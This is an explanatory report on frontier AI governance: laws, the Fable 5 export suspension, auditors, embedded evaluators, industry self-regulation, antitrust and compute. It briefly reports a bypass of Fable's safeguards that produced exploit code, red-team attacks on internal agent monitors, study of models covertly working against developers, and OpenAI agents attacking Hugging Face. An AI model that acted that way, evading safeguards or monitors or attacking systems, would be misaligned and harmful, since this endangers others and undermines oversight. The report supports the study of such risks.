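| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of large general-purpose models offered in the EU | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Doubtful if the model never reaches the market |
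| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Yes, by reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, by reporting |
| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI services open to the public | Security assessment and registration before launch | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | No |
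| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | None | No |

### Federal policy in the United States

As of late October 2026, Congress was still considering a frontier AI law, the FRONTIER Act. The Trump administration has relied on voluntary arrangements.

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary review of AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

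On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
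- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

As written, the Accord covers more of the training process than the EU's Act or China's rules. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no single testing method. The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

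Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report, but accounts differ on when that period began. MeriTalk (2026) counts from the announcement, so the deadline would be 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the deadline would be 12 February.

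At that October meeting, the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which is the part closest to self-improving AI. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the members discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton said two days later that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

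The Force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for the promises in the Accord. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

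None of these promises is directly enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, so a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be taking a legal risk. But a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting has promised very little, and punishing a false claim wouldn't give the FTC power over a training run.

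### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could override a company without any of these arrangements. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected cyber defence partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, and it disabled both versions for all users that night.

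Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as a directive to suspend access by any foreign national, including the company's own employees. The letter's terms, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), were slightly different. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law, a foreign national with permanent residence in the United States is not a foreign person. However, giving access to a US citizen working abroad would seem to require a licence because of the destination.

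Lutnick never ordered Anthropic to cut off customers in the United States who were citizens or permanent residents. But the requirement took effect immediately, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

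*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side by quoting David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's two statements do not mention such a request, but Politico also reported one, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), so the government probably did make it.

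It is harder to judge how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and the company had an obvious interest in making it sound favorable.

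Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when goods might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the powers novel.

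- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software remotely is not an export.
- The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to the whole world.

The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review), written with access to the letter, was more doubtful, because someone who sends a prompt to Fable never receives its weights or code. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions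 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the notice process that the 2018 Act requires and whether he had tested other models against the same standard.

No court answered these questions. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

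The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to new models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

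Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to a hearing or appeal. The firm represented the customer that sued, but its description matches the passage it quotes. Anthropic's promises to the government are therefore voluntary in form only.

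The suspension also affected other companies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. No law required OpenAI to limit the release this way. Trump's June order also didn't prevent the Commerce Department's action. The order's section on model review doesn't authorise a mandatory licence, but another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

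In the test case, a similar letter could bar foreign staff from the system that does the research, which would hurt a company that depends on them. But if citizens and permanent residents ran the training in American data centres, the company would export nothing, so the department could not stop the run even under this broad reading of the law. It could still threaten to block the successor's release, which would make the run less attractive to a company that needs revenue. Whether it did so would depend on a few people's judgment, because neither the evidence they need nor the standard they apply is fixed in advance.

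### Many authorities or one

These laws were not designed as one system. The work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom suggests that this can be an advantage. She studied polycentric governance, in which many formally independent bodies make decisions about the same problem. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the city's large force in similar neighbourhoods, and found that the small departments served residents at least as well. Her work supports three arguments for leaving AI to several authorities.

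Authorities close to a problem can have knowledge and legal powers that distant ones lack. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, for example, enforce the corporate and charity law under which OpenAI operates. They used that authority to secure conditions on the company's restructuring that neither Congress nor the EU had the standing to demand.

Several authorities can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. New York took most of its law's text from California's and cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act includes many of the same principles. These rules have spread quickly for legislation, but nobody has yet shown that any of them prevents accidents, so legislators may be copying them only because they passed elsewhere.

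Finally, one authority's failure doesn't remove every safeguard. When Trump left federal review voluntary, the duties in California and the EU remained in force.

In a 2010 article on climate policy, Ostrom listed several of the drawbacks, including inconsistent rules and activity that moves to places with weaker ones. AI laws have these problems, and they also have gaps. The EU's AI Act and China's rules largely don't cover internal deployment, because legislators in both places wrote them for products.

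Companies can also avoid a law by choosing where they operate. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and lost customers as a result. A developer that trains and uses a model only inside its American offices avoids the EU's AI Act without losing sales, at least until it wants to release a product there.

A developer's legal duties in different countries can also conflict. The European Commission may now demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Its staff are foreign persons under US export law, so if Lutnick's June controls had still been in force in August, Anthropic might have had to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. The controls had already barred foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein observed that some of those employees may have been the people best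 able to fix the flaw.

How well several authorities protect the public depends on whether a developer needs permission from all of them or from only one. Suppose that each of three governments would recognise a dangerous project seven times out of ten, and that their mistakes are independent. With a single government, the project goes ahead 30% of the time. If all three must agree, it goes ahead only when all three miss the danger, which happens about 3% of the time (0.3³). If the developer can take the project to whichever government allows it, it goes ahead when at least one misses the danger, which happens about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

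A developer that wants to release a model worldwide has to satisfy every country's regulator. But it can train the model in any country with enough chips and power, so one willing government can be enough. Fragmented control therefore works better for release than for self-improvement. Even for release, the gain is smaller than it would be if regulators made independent errors, because governments rely on many of the same evaluators and on data from the same companies, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

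Requiring everyone's agreement also makes it easier to block a safe model by mistake. If each of the three governments independently objects to a safe model one time in ten, at least one of them will object about 27% of the time. The June suspension may be an example. If Anthropic is right that the flaw was minor, one official's error took a model away from users in every country.

In Ostrom's successful cases, a larger authority often backed the smaller ones. In the 1960s she studied water users near Los Angeles who negotiated pumping limits among themselves and relied on state courts to make them binding. OpenAI proposed something comparable for AI in June. Its "reverse federalism" plan would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Such a law would cover developers in all fifty states and could carry penalties large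 enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. If Congress also barred the states from adding to the law, only Congress could improve it.

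## Standards bodies, auditors and industry self-regulation

Legislators leave most of the technical detail in AI law to others. California requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards and industry practice, and the EU relies on standards committees to spell out parts of its AI Act. The people who write those standards, and those who check that companies follow them, decide much of what the law requires in practice.

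### How a committee makes a standard

A technical standard is a published document describing an agreed way of doing something. International AI standards come from a committee called SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its member countries take part through national bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, which send experts to write the drafts. Many of these experts work for technology companies, which can afford to pay them for years of standards work.

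One member proposes a standard and the others vote on whether to start. A working group drafts the text and revises it as members comment. The draft then goes to a 12-week ballot in which each country has one vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A failed ballot means another draft, so the process usually takes about three years.

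Companies have abused such votes. In 1980 American steel conduit makers wanted to keep plastic conduit, a tubing that protects electrical wires, out of the National Electrical Code, a private standard that many states write into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its meeting. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the steel companies' conduct. SC 42 is harder to fill with friendly voters because each country has one vote, though a multinational can send experts through several national bodies.

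### How a standard becomes binding

A standard isn't binding by itself, but a customer can make it so by writing it into a contract, and an insurer can charge more to companies that ignore it. Pesce (2026) writes in *Delayed Neutrons* that from the 1760s Lloyd's Register sent surveyors to grade ships, and underwriters set premiums by the grade, so a badly graded ship could hardly get any cargo. Pesce argues that insurers could govern self-improving AI in the same way, because they can change premiums much faster than a parliament can change a law.

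Insurance can act as a check on AI developers if insurers can estimate the loss and the company needs the policy. Marine underwriters had many shipwrecks to learn from, and one wreck did not cause others. Pesce recognises that a flaw in a widely used AI model could produce claims everywhere at once. A very rich developer can also do without insurance for a training run inside its own data centres.

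Governments can also give a standard legal force. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline. In October 2025 the organisations let drafts skip the final vote if they passed an earlier one, and assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed texts. The Commission then proposed postponing the legal duties themselves, largely because the standards were late, and the EU has since done so.

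### What existing standards cover

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and describes a management system. A company that follows it must have an AI policy, assess the risks and social effects of its systems, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An accredited firm can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has a procedure for deciding which risks to accept, but it doesn't limit those risks, so even a reckless developer could hold one.

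The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes voluntary guidance, but it probably influences developers more through testing. It has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before public release, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. CAISI works by agreement with developers and has no power of its own to block a model.

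None of this sets rules for automated AI research. The Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk products. A company can include its internal research in its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but the standard does not limit how much compute an AI system may direct or specify who must approve its successor.

The closest thing to a formal standard for self-improving AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories must consider when assessing severe risks. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so a signatory could approve the test-case run under its own criteria.

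A standards committee can only set rules its members agree on, and AI researchers don't yet agree on which warning signs should stop a run. In the growth model's accelerating case, a numerical limit would also be obsolete by the time it was published. A standard for the records developers must keep of their AI systems' research decisions could last longer, and auditors would need one.

### What outside checkers can see and do

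Outsiders check AI companies in three main ways. Auditors compare a company's conduct with written criteria, pre-release evaluators test a nearly finished model, and embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months.

| Form | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can end it | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Records and staff, within an agreed scope | Usually the company | The company, unless a law requires the audit | None |
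| Evaluation before release | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | Governments fund their own testers; METR takes no payment | The company | None |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, to a degree that varies by company | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | The company | None |

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, is the closest thing so far to an audit of automated AI research. It lists evidence that the public could not see, including five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR used this access to criticise the report, but Anthropic had no duty to change anything in response. METR staff have also attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, in separate three-week exercises, and METR reports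 finding new vulnerabilities at both companies.

Evaluations before release usually come too late to influence training, because the developer has already used the compute. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a version without some safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

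Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to fix this with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". Negotiations were difficult, and as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

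Ten days later Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

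These rights are real, but Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's study of its research pace show their limits.

OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are much narrower. It chose four groups.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
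- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that none of the four has access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a team and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The most serious omission, for the question of who decides, is that none of the projects checks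 whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. thezvi points this out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the projects.

Even with more access, an evaluator who studies a self-improving system may depend on AI as heavily as the company does. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgment than people.

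According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change. In the test case, METR's staff at Anthropic would probably hear about the request and could tell the board they thought it unsafe. They could also publish an objection, but the company could start the run while it was still going through the redactions.

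### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on who may check AI companies. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, but doing so may help them if someone sues over harm, because an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write the auditing standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead has the agency consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

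California's AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that date, only registered auditors may perform the audits it covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency that runs the register, which can remove the auditor from it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in 2025 that the register would prepare the state for any future law requiring audits.

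Both laws address conflicts of interest, but they let companies choose and pay their auditors. SB 813 forbids only payment that depends on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 forbids auditors to look for a job with a company while auditing it, whereas an earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and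 the plants then polluted less. Checking an AI company takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so leniency would be harder to detect and the bias might well be worse. A state could copy the Gujarat scheme by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself, although there may be too few qualified groups to choose from.

Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from developers and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it still needs developers' permission for any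 access.

### Two industries that police themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes technical reports, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum cannot force a member to stop a training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now working on a separate standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, and Altman reportedly told staff that the new body should not rely on the US government to lead it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation.

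The best-known example of industry self-regulation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees about 3,300 American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from a federal law that requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

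FINRA and its predecessor also failed to discover Bernard Madoff's fraud in years of inspecting his brokerage. Madoff had been a senior figure in the predecessor. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated tips.

The nuclear industry had a stronger reason to watch its own members. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and every American operator feared that another accident would turn the public and the government against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives see each other's grades, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them to set premiums. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, federal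 law also requires every operator to contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO handled Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its managers did little. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. Peer pressure removed the managers only after this shutdown. INPO told the company's board that its management had failed, and the chairman and president soon left.

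The average US nuclear reactor had about seven emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, probably helped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period and nobody can separate the two effects.

AI developers meet few of the conditions that made these bodies work. No government agency can close a developer's training programme as the NRC closed Peach Bottom, and no law makes developers join such a body. An accident at one developer does some political damage to the others, but little financial damage. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A law could spread the financial loss by making every frontier developer pay for part of the damage that any of them causes, as nuclear operators must.

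Competition is a harder problem. American nuclear utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so their engineers could inspect one another's plants without the companies competing for customers. In the test case, a rival's engineers would learn how the developer planned to build the system's successor, and their employer would gain if they advised against the run. FINRA's model suits AI better because FINRA employs its own inspectors. Inspectors at a similar body for AI would still have to judge risks that experts dispute, whereas nuclear operators could count emergency shutdowns.

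### Why competition law gets in the way

Developers who agree through an industry body to slow down could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise to slow AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, though it exempts some whose benefits reach consumers.

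A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow development. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because competitors can't defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. That agreement harmed the public and an AI slowdown might protect it, but both would be agreements among competitors to develop a technology more slowly.

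A developer can still pause development on its own. Developers can probably also share technical warnings, since the antitrust agencies said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. Broader federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have been useful, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by summer 2026.

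Companies and legislators have proposed exemptions of very different sizes.

- Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Legislators have folded the proposal into an annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays.
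- Dario Amodei, as part of his plan to coordinate the pace of development, asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
- AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Only the last would clearly protect an agreement to delay training runs. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current talks with Anthropic and Google, but those talks appear to be about safety cooperation rather than a slowdown.

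FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Their worry is reasonable, because the largest developers could use a joint safety threshold to hold back a rival that was about to overtake them.

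Companies that want to agree on a slowdown have some options under existing antitrust law, but none suits the purpose well. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages for registered research ventures and standards bodies, but Holland & Knight thinks it would protect a slowdown only in part. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and the attorney general has approved. Donald Trump could in principle use it for a slowdown, but he has said he opposes one.

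Congress could also place an AI industry body under a federal regulator, as it did with FINRA. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could set fixed commissions, which antitrust law would normally forbid, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A regulator that could approve or reject a joint limit on training runs might give developers similar protection. It could also check whether the limit served the public or just the largest companies, and enforce it against a developer that refused to join.

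## Compute as a means of directing and limiting development

A regulator that wants to limit AI development needs an input it can count, and compute is the easiest to count. Research also depends on ideas and data, but researchers can share ideas in conversation, and anyone can copy a dataset without removing the original. A chip can only be in one place, costs tens of thousands of dollars, and draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and its maker can refuse to sell it.

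Chips also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), developers stop training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. A developer that can't buy new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps all its old ones. Compute controls do much less to limit the use of a finished model, because its weights are as easy to copy as any other data and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

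### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, and Nvidia's accounted for more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

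Memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, are the best places to watch for secret orders of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that both are used almost entirely for AI chips, whereas the four leading US designers use only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers. The rest go into phones, computers and other products, so a secret order would be easier to hide among them.

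A rule on new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, chips sold in the first year of a new rule would make up about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year (1 − 1/2.5), and chips sold in the first two years would make up about 84% by the end of the second.

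Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million, although the ranges of these estimates overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Cloud companies therefore have some power over the developers that rent from them, within the limits of their contracts. Google is both one of Anthropic's main suppliers and its direct competitor.

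Compute is divided even more unevenly between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate relies on customs records, which can miss smuggled chips, so China's share may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chip designer Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

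### Four ways to divide the stock

Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run more chips for one buyer means fewer for others. There are four main ways to decide who gets the chips.

| Method | Who decides | Effect on small actors | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Sellers and the richest buyers | They pay more or go without | Nothing to evade, but rich buyers can reserve supply years ahead |
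| Government order or export licence | Officials, usually case by case | Paperwork and delay hurt them most | Smuggling, shell companies, renting abroad |
| Quota or cap | Whoever sets the total, then whoever shares it out | Depends on exemptions for small orders | Split orders, chips just below the limit |
| Public provision | A panel that reviews applications | They get chips they could not afford | Misleading applications; large companies buy elsewhere |

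Price determines how most compute is allocated today. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists. The largest buyers are also trying to secure future production, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new memory lines. Allocation by price does not take safety into account. In the test case, the developer has already paid for the chips, so the market places no further limit on their use.

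Export licences give officials a say over chip sales abroad, but officials can use it for purposes that have little to do with AI safety. In January 2026 the US government began to allow sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China on a case-by-case basis. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. In November the government tightened its rules. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one company suspected of diverting chips to China because he wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

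The Biden administration tried quotas in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule capped imports of advanced chips by a middle tier of countries that ranged from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the cap, so buyers could have used them to get around it. Small orders needed no licence, which protected universities and start-ups but also gave large buyers a reason to split their purchases. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and has now repealed it, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked. A quota also doesn't determine who gets the chips within it, and if holders can sell their share, the chips again go to the highest bidders.

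Of the four, only public provision gives small actors more computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and researchers apply for time on it. The panel that reviews applications can favour safety research, so public provision can also direct development. But the machine has only about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and it doesn't slow OpenAI down. A government could limit development this way only if it owned most of the chips.

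### The American rules of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

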